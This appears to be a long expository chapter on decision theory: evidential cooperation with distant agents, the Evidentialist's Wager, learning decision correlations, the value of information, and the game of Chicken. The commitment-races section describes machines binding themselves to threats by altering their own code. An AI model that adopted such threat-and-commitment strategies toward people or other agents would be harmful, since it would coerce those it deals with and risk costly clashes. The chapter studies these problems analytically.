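Someone can have reason to help an agent who could never return the favour, because their choice is evidence about whether a third agent, who can help them, will choose to do so.

An act is evidence only about agents who have the same reason for it. Dennis, a player in the postal game, might like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but the other players don't share his interest in that rule. If he exempts himself because he wants more money, he should expect another player, Dana, to exempt herself for the same reason. Similarly, someone who cooperates because of Oesterheld's argument learns nothing from that choice about people who have never heard of the argument or who reject it.

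The correlations need not be strong. In the postal game, cooperating costs $5 and could bring $2 from each of 19 others, so it pays if the correlation with each is above 5/38, or about 0.13. With more agents, the threshold is lower. Oesterheld calculates that if one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, that agent should expect 10 million more cooperators.

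He denies that this is a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous reward. If the other agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another, many of them will almost certainly cooperate. Similarly, if each of a million balls in a box has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box will almost certainly contain many blue balls. But the 1% might reflect a doubt that applies to all the agents at once. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument for such cooperation is sound, and that every agent who considers it will find out whether it is. Then there is a 1% chance of a billion more cooperators and a 99% chance of none. The expected number is still 10 million, but the gamble now resembles the doomsday device that used one digit of pi for every world, and anyone whose values aren't linear should treat it differently from the case where decisions are independent.

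A more recent objection, from DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), is that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. Suppose half of the agents share Alice's values and half hold different ones, and each can give up 1 unit for its own values to produce 10 for the others'. If her correlation with every agent is 0.3, then for each pair of agents, one of each kind, her helping is evidence of a gain of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units for her values and a loss of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If her correlation is still 0.3 with agents who share her values but only 0.02 with the rest, the expected gain falls to 0.2 and the loss stays at 0.3, so her helping would be evidence of a net loss for her values.

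Oesterheld expects a smaller gap, because agents with all kinds of values can use the same decision theory. Nobody has a good way to measure either correlation. The idea is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on it says the topic isn't currently among the organisation's research priorities.

### A wager on evidential decision theory

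Distant agents might matter even to someone who thinks evidential decision theory is probably wrong. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, adapts Newcomb's problem for an altruist. One box holds a single dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second holds ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor expected the altruist to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

Under causal decision theory, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only the second. Under evidential decision theory, taking only the second box saves an expected 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, so taking only the second is better by 8.8 lives. If the altruist has 99% credence in causal decision theory and 1% in evidential decision theory, the stakes can be weighted by these credences. The altruist should then take both boxes, because the case for both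 comes to 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and the case for only the second comes to 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088.

Distant agents who face the same problem make no difference to the causal calculation, because the altruist's choice doesn't affect them. But they raise the evidential stakes, because the altruist's taking one box is evidence that they also take one box and save lives. The evidential stakes have to grow by a factor of 0.99 / 0.088 = 11.25 to match the causal ones. If the altruist's choice makes each other agent just 1% more likely to take one box, each adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes, so 1,025 such agents are enough. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that altruists should usually follow evidential decision theory even if they are fairly sure it is false. The argument doesn't work for people who care only about the box in front of them.

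Combining two theories into one weighted sum is open to question. In its favour, most people would leave a stick of gum in the first box if taking only the second might mean a million doses of the cure, and would change their minds if the stakes were reversed. They seem to take both theories into account. But people can also be unsure whether to weigh theories this way, unsure how to handle that doubt, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and don't claim to have solved it.

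In an infinite universe, the altruist would have infinitely many exact copies. The total number of doses would be infinite whatever the altruist's choice revealed about the copies, so comparing totals would favour neither act. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the acts within larger and larger regions around the altruist. As the region grows, the evidential stakes grow without limit while the causal stakes stay the same, so any credence above 0 in evidential decision theory is eventually enough to favour the act it recommends. They admit this method conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

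### Agents who choose the opposite

The wager assumes that distant agents tend to do what the altruist does, but some might tend to do the opposite. If 3,000 agents were each 1% more likely to take one box when the altruist does, and 2,000 were each 1% less likely, the net effect would equal that of 1,000 agents, just short of the 1,025 needed. If the two groups were the same size, their effects would cancel out.

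MacAskill and colleagues answer that people should expect others to resemble them unless they have reason to think they are special, and that an exact balance between similar and opposite agents would be a remarkable coincidence. If opposites were more common, evidential decision theory would recommend taking both boxes, and the distant agents would still determine the choice.

There is also a mathematical limit on how opposed a group can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. More generally, count each of n agents as 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of the total is the sum of the n individual variances and the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs. A variance can't be negative, and no agent's own variance exceeds 1/4, so the covariances can't add up to less than −n/4. The average covariance is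 therefore at least

−(n/4) / (n(n − 1)) = −1 / (4(n − 1)).

For 1,001 agents, the average across pairs can be no lower than −0.00025 but can be as high as +0.25. Oesterheld uses this lower bound to argue that positive links can matter far more than negative ones in a large population. The bound applies only to the average pair, so a particular agent could still be an exception.

An agent can also make the same choices as the altruist but want the opposite results. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, an altruist can take either a box that may hold $20,000 for charity or both the box and a sure $10,000 for charity. An evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, all of which goes to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin reduces the value of the evidential case for taking one box from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal case for taking both is worth $10,000.

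Research into how many agents are evil twins could change the answer by weakening the correlation between the altruist's choice and the evil twins' choices, even though the research is observational. Suppose 60% of the agents who reason like the altruist share the altruist's values and 40%, the evil twins, have opposing values. If all of them investigate and get accurate results, the first group learns that it is the majority and the second that it is the minority. The two groups then have different evidence, so the altruist's choice reveals less about what the evil twins will do than it did before.

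### Whether there is anything to learn correlations from

Martín Soto argues that agents have no ground truth from which to learn about decision correlations, whereas their beliefs about a digit of pi can turn out right or wrong. A decision correlation combines two conditional credences, and only one of the conditions will ever be true. If Alice refuses, nothing shows what Bob would have done if she had helped, because "Alice's program helps" was false all along.

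The following two forecasters illustrate the problem:

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that Alice helps | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Credence that Bob helps if Alice does | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Credence that Bob helps if Alice refuses | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Decision correlation | 0.6 | −0.1 |

If Alice loses 1 by helping and gains 10 by being helped, then helping is worth 5 to her under the first forecaster's correlation and −2 under the second's. If she trusts the second forecaster and refuses, both forecasters turn out equally accurate, because they differed only about what would happen if she helped. This could happen every time she faces such a choice.

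In Soto's main example, Alice considers a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. She studies his program and concludes that he would react badly, so she doesn't commit. Bob studies her program and concludes that he would have reciprocated. They miss a deal that both wanted, and no later event corrects either of them. Talking may not help, because if Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate if he says "coconut", he still has to judge what a program that produces this sentence would do if he said the word, and his judgement may differ from hers.

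Observational questions can raise a similar difficulty, since nobody sees what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Doctors get around this by randomly assigning treatments to many patients. The same method can't measure a decision correlation between agents who have no contact. If a coin toss decided what Alice did, her act would no longer reflect her reasoning, so it would reveal nothing about an agent who reasons as she does. Occasional random acts may help agents who can respond to each other, just as they can teach an agent what taking the $10 bill pays. But Soto notes that they could also disrupt existing cooperation.

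Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often call expected utilities subjective without formally separating them from objective ones. He represents an agent's model of the world by a separate variable, so that one can compare the model with the facts about a population. Such facts exist for smoking and cancer, but when two distant programs each make one choice, it is hard to say what the model should be compared with, which is another form of Soto's worry.

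Some estimates of correlation are better supported than others. An agent doesn't know in advance which condition will be true, so it uses the same rules of thumb for both, and what happens when one of them comes true is evidence about those rules. People can also check how often similar programs agree on problems where both outputs are known. Someone who gave near-identical programs a correlation of 0 would have to ignore a long record of such programs doing the same thing. There is much less evidence about agents that are only loosely similar.

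Soto's own proposal for settling disagreements relies on such records. Suppose two partners disagree about how strongly their joint choice correlates with a third agent's. Each applies their rules of thumb to other mathematical questions, which do have answers, and they then give more weight to the rules that predicted best. In logical induction, they would pool both reasoners' traders into one market and give it all the information either reasoner had. The partners have to trust that rules that work on ordinary mathematics also work on conditions that never come true. The two forecasters show that this can fail, since a perfect record on facts is compatible with different views about everything else. The pooled market might also learn enough to determine the third agent's choice, which would leave no correlation to measure.

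Soto is mildly optimistic that very capable agents would arrive at similar rules. He puts the chance that such agents fail to coordinate for this reason at about 20%, assuming they want to coordinate and setting aside other obstacles, such as races to commit first.

### Which evidence about correlation is worth buying

Finnveden asks when an evidential decision theorist should give something up to learn more about correlations. He assumes that no agent predicts another. Agents observe nothing that reveals what others do, except their own choices and the effects of those choices, and their choices are linked only because they may be reasoning in similar ways. His results don't apply to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's accuracy clearly matters.

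When two agents are in the same position, the answer agrees with common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Their correlation is either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal credence, and each has a button that reveals which. Without the button, the average correlation is 0.3, so paying is worth 0.3 × $3 − $1 = −$0.10. If both press the button and pay only when the correlation is 0.5, the plan is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1) = $0.25, so they should press if it costs less than 25 cents.

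Finnveden describes two kinds of fact that such a button could reveal. The first is whether Bob uses a method of reasoning like Alice's, which is an observational question. The second is what Alice would conclude on reflection, if she already has all the information she will ever get about both programs but does not know what correlation it supports. Her uncertainty is then logical at best, and perhaps philosophical in a way that no theory of logical uncertainty covers. The calculation is the same for both kinds, but he warns that the second is likely to cause all the usual problems of applying probability to logical questions.

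Alice can't safely use her own choice as evidence when she estimates Bob's correlation with her. If she takes that choice as given, the estimate is always 0, because a known choice can't become more or less likely. Evidence from other sources may raise or lower the correlation, but on average it leaves the correlation unchanged. In the button example, the average of 0.5 and 0.1 is the original 0.3.

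### What an agent would want its successor to do

Now suppose Alice and Bob each build a machine to play the game for them, and each machine can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build a machine that always refuses, or one that follows updateless choice and expects a similar machine on Bob's side to act as it does. She has a credence of 1/2 that Bob builds the updateless kind, and she thinks her choice of machine is no evidence about his.

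The updateless machine would cooperate, because by its calculation cooperating has an expected value of −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4, which is more than refusing has. But Alice has a 50% chance of receiving $10 from Bob's machine whichever machine she builds, so she builds the one that always refuses, which leaves her with an expected $5.

The updateless machine acts on its own correlation with Bob's machine, which doesn't help Alice when she chooses what to build. If her choice of machine correlated with Bob's, building one that cooperates would be worthwhile whenever that correlation was above 0.1. Finnveden concludes that an agent using evidential decision theory would want its successor to act on the correlations the agent had when it made the successor. He suspects this holds generally but doesn't prove it. The conclusion relies on his assumption about prediction, because if Alice and Bob could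 inspect each other's machines, the updateless one would be a much better choice.

Unlike the updateless chooser who pays in counterfactual mugging, Alice's ideal successor asks whom Alice's decision was evidence about. It may keep looking for evidence on that question, and it should change whom it helps based on what it finds.

### Helping the agent who can influence you

Correlations can also run in only one direction. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to one of the others, or $2 to send $3 to both. Alice has a correlation of 0.5 with Bob, Bob with Carol, and Carol with Alice, and each has a correlation of 0 with the remaining person. This might happen if each had already learned something about what one of the others chose. Finnveden calls these correlations "influence", so Alice can influence Bob but Bob can't influence Alice, although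 none of them causes anything the others do.

Alice can influence Bob, Bob can influence Carol, and Carol can influence Alice. Alice does better by helping Carol than by helping Bob. If she helps Carol, who can influence her, Bob's matching act is to help the person who can influence him, who is Alice. That is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to her. If she helps Bob, his matching act is to help Carol, so Alice would pay $1 for evidence that Carol receives money. Bob and Carol can reason in the same way, so each helps the one who can influence them.

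The same pattern determines which evidence is worth having. Suppose each of the three correlations of 0.5 is really either 1 or 0, with equal credence, and that for 10 cents anyone can find out which value one of them has. They commit in advance to a complete plan, and Alice considers three:

| Alice's plan | Expected value to Alice |
|---|---|
| Help Carol without investigating | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |
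| Investigate whether she can influence Bob, and help Carol only if so | 0.25 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.15 |
| Investigate whether Carol can influence her, and help Carol only if so | 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.90 |

With the second plan, Alice pays only half the time, but Bob's matching plan is to check whether he can influence Carol. He sends Alice money only if that is also true, so her chance of receiving it falls to 1/4. With the third plan, Bob's matching step is to check whether Alice can influence him. Whenever her choice is evidence about his, he finds that she can, and he pays.

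So Alice should give something up to learn who can influence her, but she would do worse if she made her help depend on whom she can influence. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he still finds it puzzling. It seems less strange when two agents are equally correlated with each other, because the same evidence then shows both whether Alice can influence the other agent and whether that agent can influence her.

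When the evidence comes from reflection, Alice has to stop reflecting before she knows what the other agents will choose. She gains by working out how closely their reasoning resembles her own, but once she knows their choices, her correlation with them falls to 0 and she no longer has a reason to help.

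## Deciding how long to think, and what thinking may change

Suppose a quizmaster pays £10 to anyone who correctly states whether the quadrillionth digit of pi is even or odd. For someone with a credence of 1/2 in each, a guess is worth 0.5 × £10 = £5. Someone who calculates the digit first is sure of the £10 but has to pay £c for the calculation. Calculating is therefore worth £(10 − c), which is better than guessing when c is below 5.

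The same calculation applies to finding out how the covered coin landed, if lifting the cup costs £c. Lifting it is worthwhile if c is less than 5. With the £4 ticket, knowing the answer was worth only £2, because it could only prevent a 50% chance of wasting £4.

A friend who peeks under the cup and reports the right face 80% of the time raises the value of a guess from £5 to £8, so the report is worth up to £3. A quick program that gave the right parity 80% of the time would also be worth £3. But information that can't change the choice is worth nothing. If someone has a credence of 0.9 in heads and the friend reports tails, they should lower it only to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and still guess heads.

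### Free information for a lone decider

I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. Learning something for free before choosing never lowers expected utility, and it raises expected utility if there is any chance that the information will change the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also sketched the argument in an unpublished note.

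The friend's report shows how the proof works. Each entry below is £10 times the probability that the friend makes that report and the guess is right:

| | Guess heads | Guess tails |
|---|---|---|
| Friend reports heads | £4 | £1 |
| Friend reports tails | £1 | £4 |

A person who guesses without hearing the report has to pick one column, and each column adds up to £5. A person who hears it can pick the better entry in each row, for a total of £8. If g(k, j) is the entry for report k and act j, then

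Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j),

because taking the best entry in every row can never give less than staying in one column.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out what the theorem assumes. Gathering the information must not change what the person can do afterwards. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses up the match he was supposed to keep dry. The person must also expect to condition on what they learn and then choose the best act. A prisoner has good reason to decline an experiment if his captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever it shows.

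Good's theorem can fail under evidential decision theory. Suppose the demon in Newcomb's problem lets people look inside the blue box before choosing, and predicts just as accurately for those who look. Whatever they see, they will take both boxes, since that gets them £1,000 more. If her predictions are 95% accurate, an evidential theorist expects £950,000 without looking but £51,000 after looking, and so would pay up to £899,000 to keep the box closed. A causal theorist takes both boxes either way and loses nothing by looking. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds in causal decision theory.

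*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion clearly false. Wheeler holds that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, which people should weigh like any other cost. Someone deciding whether to look can usually use either description, as long as they include the £899,000 in the calculation.

### Learning by thought alone

Good's theorem in its original form gives nobody a reason to calculate a digit of pi, because it describes a logically omniscient reasoner who already knows every digit. Skyrms extends it to people who change their credences just by thinking, provided they trust the process. Roughly, they must meet the condition

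P(claim | my final credence in the claim will be x) = x.

This means that if they learned only that they would end up with a credence of x, they would adopt that credence now.

A person's present credence is therefore the weighted average of the credences they might end up with. The mathematician who started with a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture had a 0.325 chance of finding an apparent proof and ending at about 0.92, and a 0.675 chance of not finding one and ending at about 0.30. The weighted average is 0.5, so if the search takes no time or effort, she can't expect to end up worse off by searching.

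Ulysses doesn't meet the condition. He expects to believe that the rocks are safe once he hears the sirens' song, but he doesn't now regard that future belief as a reason to think they are. So he arranges either not to hear the song or to be unable to act on it. Someone who expects to accept a bad idea after thinking about it all night has the same reason to stop thinking about it earlier.

Even when each step of thinking is free and trustworthy, always taking another step can be a mistake. If free information never ran out, someone who always waited for more would never act. Skyrms also describes a demon who has predicted which of two boxes a person will choose and hidden money in the other, $1,000 if it is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. Being about to take B is evidence that the money is in A, and switching to A is evidence that it is in B. If the person gets nothing for failing to decide,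 they may do better to pick a box at once. Good's theorem compares choosing now with learning something and then choosing, so it doesn't apply to a method of thinking that might never end in a choice.

### The cost of finding out the cost

People often don't know how much a calculation will cost. Suppose someone playing for the quizmaster's £10 thinks that calculating the digit will cost either £2 or £12, with equal credence. Finishing the calculation whatever it costs is worth 10 − 7 = £3, less than the £5 for guessing. They do better to start calculating and give up after spending £2 if they have no answer by then:

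0.5 × (10 − 2) + 0.5 × (5 − 2) = £5.50.

If an adviser told them the cost, they would calculate only if it was £2. That would be worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = £6.50, so the advice is worth up to £1. Without an adviser, they could try to work out the cost themselves, but that would also take thought, and they may not know how much.

The economist Barton Lipman studied this regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). In one example from the paper, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. If the agent's credence that the number is prime is 1/2, knowing the answer is worth $50 on average. The agent could try to calculate the answer, but might not know whether its calculator can do so. It could buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language, but it may be just as unsure whether those are worth the trouble.

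It seems inconsistent to say that an agent can't find the best act but can find the best way of looking for it. Lipman responds by building a complete list of options. He starts with the acts, then adds every procedure for choosing among them, every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. At each round he also adds the agent's doubts about the new options. After infinitely many rounds the list is usually still incomplete, because it may lack procedures that draw on all the earlier rounds at once. But he proves that the list stops growing if the rounds continue far enough beyond that point, provided a single calculation can reveal only a limited amount. The list then includes every way of resolving a doubt about an option, so all the agent can do is choose the option that seems best.

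Lipman's result partly answers Savage, who had suspected that any attempt to account for the time and effort that thinking takes would end in paradox, by showing that a consistent model exists. The economist modelling the agent goes through the infinite list, so the agent doesn't have to. But the result doesn't ensure that the option that seems best is a good one.

Lipman's model doesn't formally distinguish logical from observational uncertainty. If an agent doesn't know what a fact implies, the model treats the implication as depending on the state of the world. It allows some states to be logically inconsistent, much like Hacking's personally possible worlds.

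The regress also affects observation, because deciding whether to look takes thought. But it is usually obvious how much effort lifting a cup will take, while a person may not discover how much effort a calculation takes until they have done most of it.

### When finding out is a weakness

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each can swerve or dare, which means to keep going. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first:

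| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Alice is 97% confident that Bob will swerve, her expected payoff is 0.03 × (−10) = −0.3 from daring and about −0.5 from swerving, so she should dare. If she could learn his choice first, she would swerve in the 3% of cases where he dares, and her expected payoff would rise to 0.03 × (−1) = −0.03.

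That improvement relies on Bob's choice not depending on whether Alice will learn it. If he knows that she will learn it and respond, he should dare, because she will then swerve. She ends up with −1, so being able to learn his choice has made her worse off.

Alice might find out that Bob will dare by seeing him throw his steering wheel out of the window or, if Bob is a program, by working out what his code does. Once she is sure, she has the same reason to swerve either way. But she may find it easier to avoid looking than to avoid thinking. Martín Soto points out that a player can learn something about what the other will do just by considering the incentives in the game.

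An agent that works out what its opponent will do may therefore give way, so the opponent gains by committing to dare before either has thought much. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the resulting rush to commit. He calls agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, ignoring how the situation came about, both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when threats are likely to work and give in to credible ones. The agent that commits first has the advantage, where "first" means that the other learns of the commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time. The first agent may have committed without knowing anything about the other.

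Such a commitment is a gamble. Suppose Alice commits to dare, and Bob learns of this in time and swerves with probability r, but otherwise dares. Her commitment has an expected value of −10 × (1 − r), which is better than the −1 she gets for swerving only if r is above 0.9.

If both commit to dare, both get −10. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two machines each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. The first counts it as bullying to demand more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained. The second uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they have to divide £100, and the second can't take more than £50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side two thirds of its maximum, which is £66.67 for the first and £33.33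 for the second. The Nash solution is £50 each. If the first insists on £66.67 and the second on £50, their demands exceed the total by £16.67, and each considers the other a bully.

One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought it through, when they may be less wise in the relevant ways than the people who now discuss the problem. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers, in part, that people find it hard to bind themselves, while a machine can do it by altering its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to commit to that.

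*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, proposed a simple defence in which an agent avoids simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining hope was that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments, such as the £16.67 above, from leading to disaster.

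### Soto's trade-off and Yudkowsky's reply

Soto sees a general trade-off behind these races. An agent that lets its choice depend on a piece of information can use that information better, but others who can influence what it learns gain power over its choice. If Alice always responds to what Bob does, she never gets less than −1, but she gives him a reason to dare. If she always dares, she may get 0 but risks −10.

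Soto argues that if an agent learned everything before deciding which information to use, that decision would itself depend on what it had learned, so others could still influence it. The agent can avoid the trade-off if it knows exactly when the information will be useful. For example, if the trillionth digit of pi were useful only for answering a question on a television quiz, the agent could resolve to use the digit there and ignore it everywhere else. But agents can rarely foresee their future so precisely.

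Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that updateless choice doesn't require ignorance also applies here. Alice can learn that Bob is going to dare and still dare, if that was the best policy beforehand. Yudkowsky thinks an agent could have a reason to stay ignorant only if someone perverse punished it just for learning something, and was worse off for doing so.

Soto agrees, and says that describing updateless agents as scared of information was a simplification. He argues that an agent has to decide in advance which information its choice will depend on. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, so their policies may clash.

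Agents can clash even if their priors are similar. Suppose Alice and Bob each think there is a 95% chance that the other will yield to someone committed to daring and a 5% chance that the other will dare regardless. Always daring is worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 to each of them, while yielding is worth about −1 if the other exploits it. Both therefore commit to always daring, and they crash. Neither avoided any information, and each followed the policy that looked best from their prior. Had each put the chance of the other daring regardless at 15%, daring would have been worth −1.5 and both would have yielded.

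Greater intelligence might not solve this. Soto points out that as a machine gets stronger at Go, it can beat humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Stronger agents may get better at cooperating, but also at taking advantage of each other.

A commenter on Soto's essay suggests yielding to a bully only some of the time. Suppose Alice's policy is to dare 6% of the time when Bob has committed to daring. Bob then expects 0.06 × (−10) = −0.6 from committing, which is worse than the −0.5 he would get if both swerved. If he commits anyway, Alice expects 0.06 × (−10) + 0.94 × (−1) = −1.54, which is 0.54 worse than the −1 she would get by always yielding. The policy deters Bob only if he takes it into account before committing. Soto adds that Bob may have his own idea of a fair result and punish Alice for not accepting it.

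### Possibilities missing from the prior

An agent that commits early may also be unaware of some possibilities. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes that when an updateless agent thinks of a new possibility, it should ask what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of that possibility, and then follow the policy that is best under that prior. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its policy.

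Suppose that Bob can predict Alice perfectly, and that he dares only if he predicts that she will swerve in response. Alice therefore decides always to dare, expecting him to swerve, but then she sees him dare. She considers for the first time that he might be "crazy" and dare no matter what she does. If p is the prior probability she now thinks she should have given to his being crazy, a policy of always daring is worth −10 × p, and a policy of swerving when he dares is worth −1. She should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10.

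If Alice instead conditioned on what she has seen, she would be certain that Bob was daring and would swerve whatever p was. But if p is 0.05, an open-minded updateless Alice keeps going even though she can see that Bob is daring, and they crash.

If p is 0.5, Alice swerves, so a Bob who isn't crazy can exploit her by daring just to make her think he might be crazy. He then gets 0 and she gets −1. A stricter version of the rule would have Alice ignore a new possibility whenever considering it would let others exploit her. But with p at 0.5, ignoring the possibility that Bob is crazy lowers her expected payoff from −1 to −5. *Open-minded updatelessness* favours the exploitable version because it has the higher expected value under her revised prior.

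A new possibility may occur to someone because they see something, as Alice does, or because they think for longer. Being unaware of a possibility therefore doesn't fit neatly into either observational or logical uncertainty. Before the possibility occurred to Alice, she had no credence in it to revise.

LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the approach more broadly as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. This description leaves open which changes to allow.

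### Using calculations but not observations to change the policy

The distinction between logical and observational uncertainty provides one possible answer. The previous discussion of counterfactual mugging mentioned a commenter on Soto's essay who would have an agent learn from its calculations but treat its observations updatelessly. One way to write the rule is that at time t the agent follows the policy π that maximises

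Vₜ(π) = Σ P(w) × Uₜ(π, w),

where the sum is over all the ways w that the world might be. P(w) is the agent's prior, which observations never change. Uₜ(π, w) is its current estimate of what the policy would yield in w, which it revises as it calculates. In the mugging, seeing the coin therefore leaves the value of paying at $4,950, while working out an unfavourable digit lowers it to −$100.

One of the two advantages the commenter claims for this rule is that it lets agents cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems common in the real world. The game of Chicken shows how this could work. Suppose Bob will send Alice a program to play for him, and he predicts how she will respond to each of two programs. One always dares, and the other swerves if it expects her to dare. If her policy is to swerve against the first, he sends that one, and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare against either, he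 sends the second, and she gets 0. Alice has to calculate what each program does, but she observes which one arrives. The rule lets her use the calculation to choose the policy of daring, and then keep to it whichever program she receives. She should do this as long as the prior chance that Bob sends the first program regardless of her policy is below 1/10.

The other advantage is that agents have no reason to avoid clear thinking. The commenter therefore expects commitment races to end reasonably, because agents would keep thinking until they understood their situation.

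This second claim seems too strong. Suppose Alice has a full description of Bob, including the program he will use, so what he will do is a purely logical question. If she works out that he will dare, then under the rule she swerves. If Bob can predict this, he has a reason to dare. Alice might therefore gain by committing to dare before she does the calculation, provided that Bob would notice and swerve.

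An agent that follows the rule also gives up the expected gain of $4,950 in a logical counterfactual mugging. If the chance of ever meeting one is 1 in 1,000, the average loss is $4.95, which may be worth accepting in order to think freely. The loss is larger if bargaining often has the same structure, as Soto suspects. The agent can also lose its reason to cooperate with a similar agent once it has calculated what that agent will do.

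Soto doubts that every agent would follow the rule. He says he would follow it himself if he were very sure that all the others did and had reliable ways of deterring exploitation. But agents that start with different priors may commit themselves before they have time to reach the same view. They might also disagree about what counts as a calculation, given Quine's objection.

The commenter accepts doing worse against agents that break the rule, and how much worse depends on how common those agents are. Suppose two agents who follow the rule both swerve, an agent who breaks it always dares, and a follower works this out and swerves. Choosing whether to follow the rule then has the same payoffs as Chicken, with following as swerving and breaking as daring. If a fraction f of the other agents break the rule, following it is worth −f − 0.5 × (1 − f) and breaking it is worth −10 × f. Following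 is better if f is above 1/19, or about 5%. But if everyone else follows the rule, an agent gains 0.5 by breaking it.
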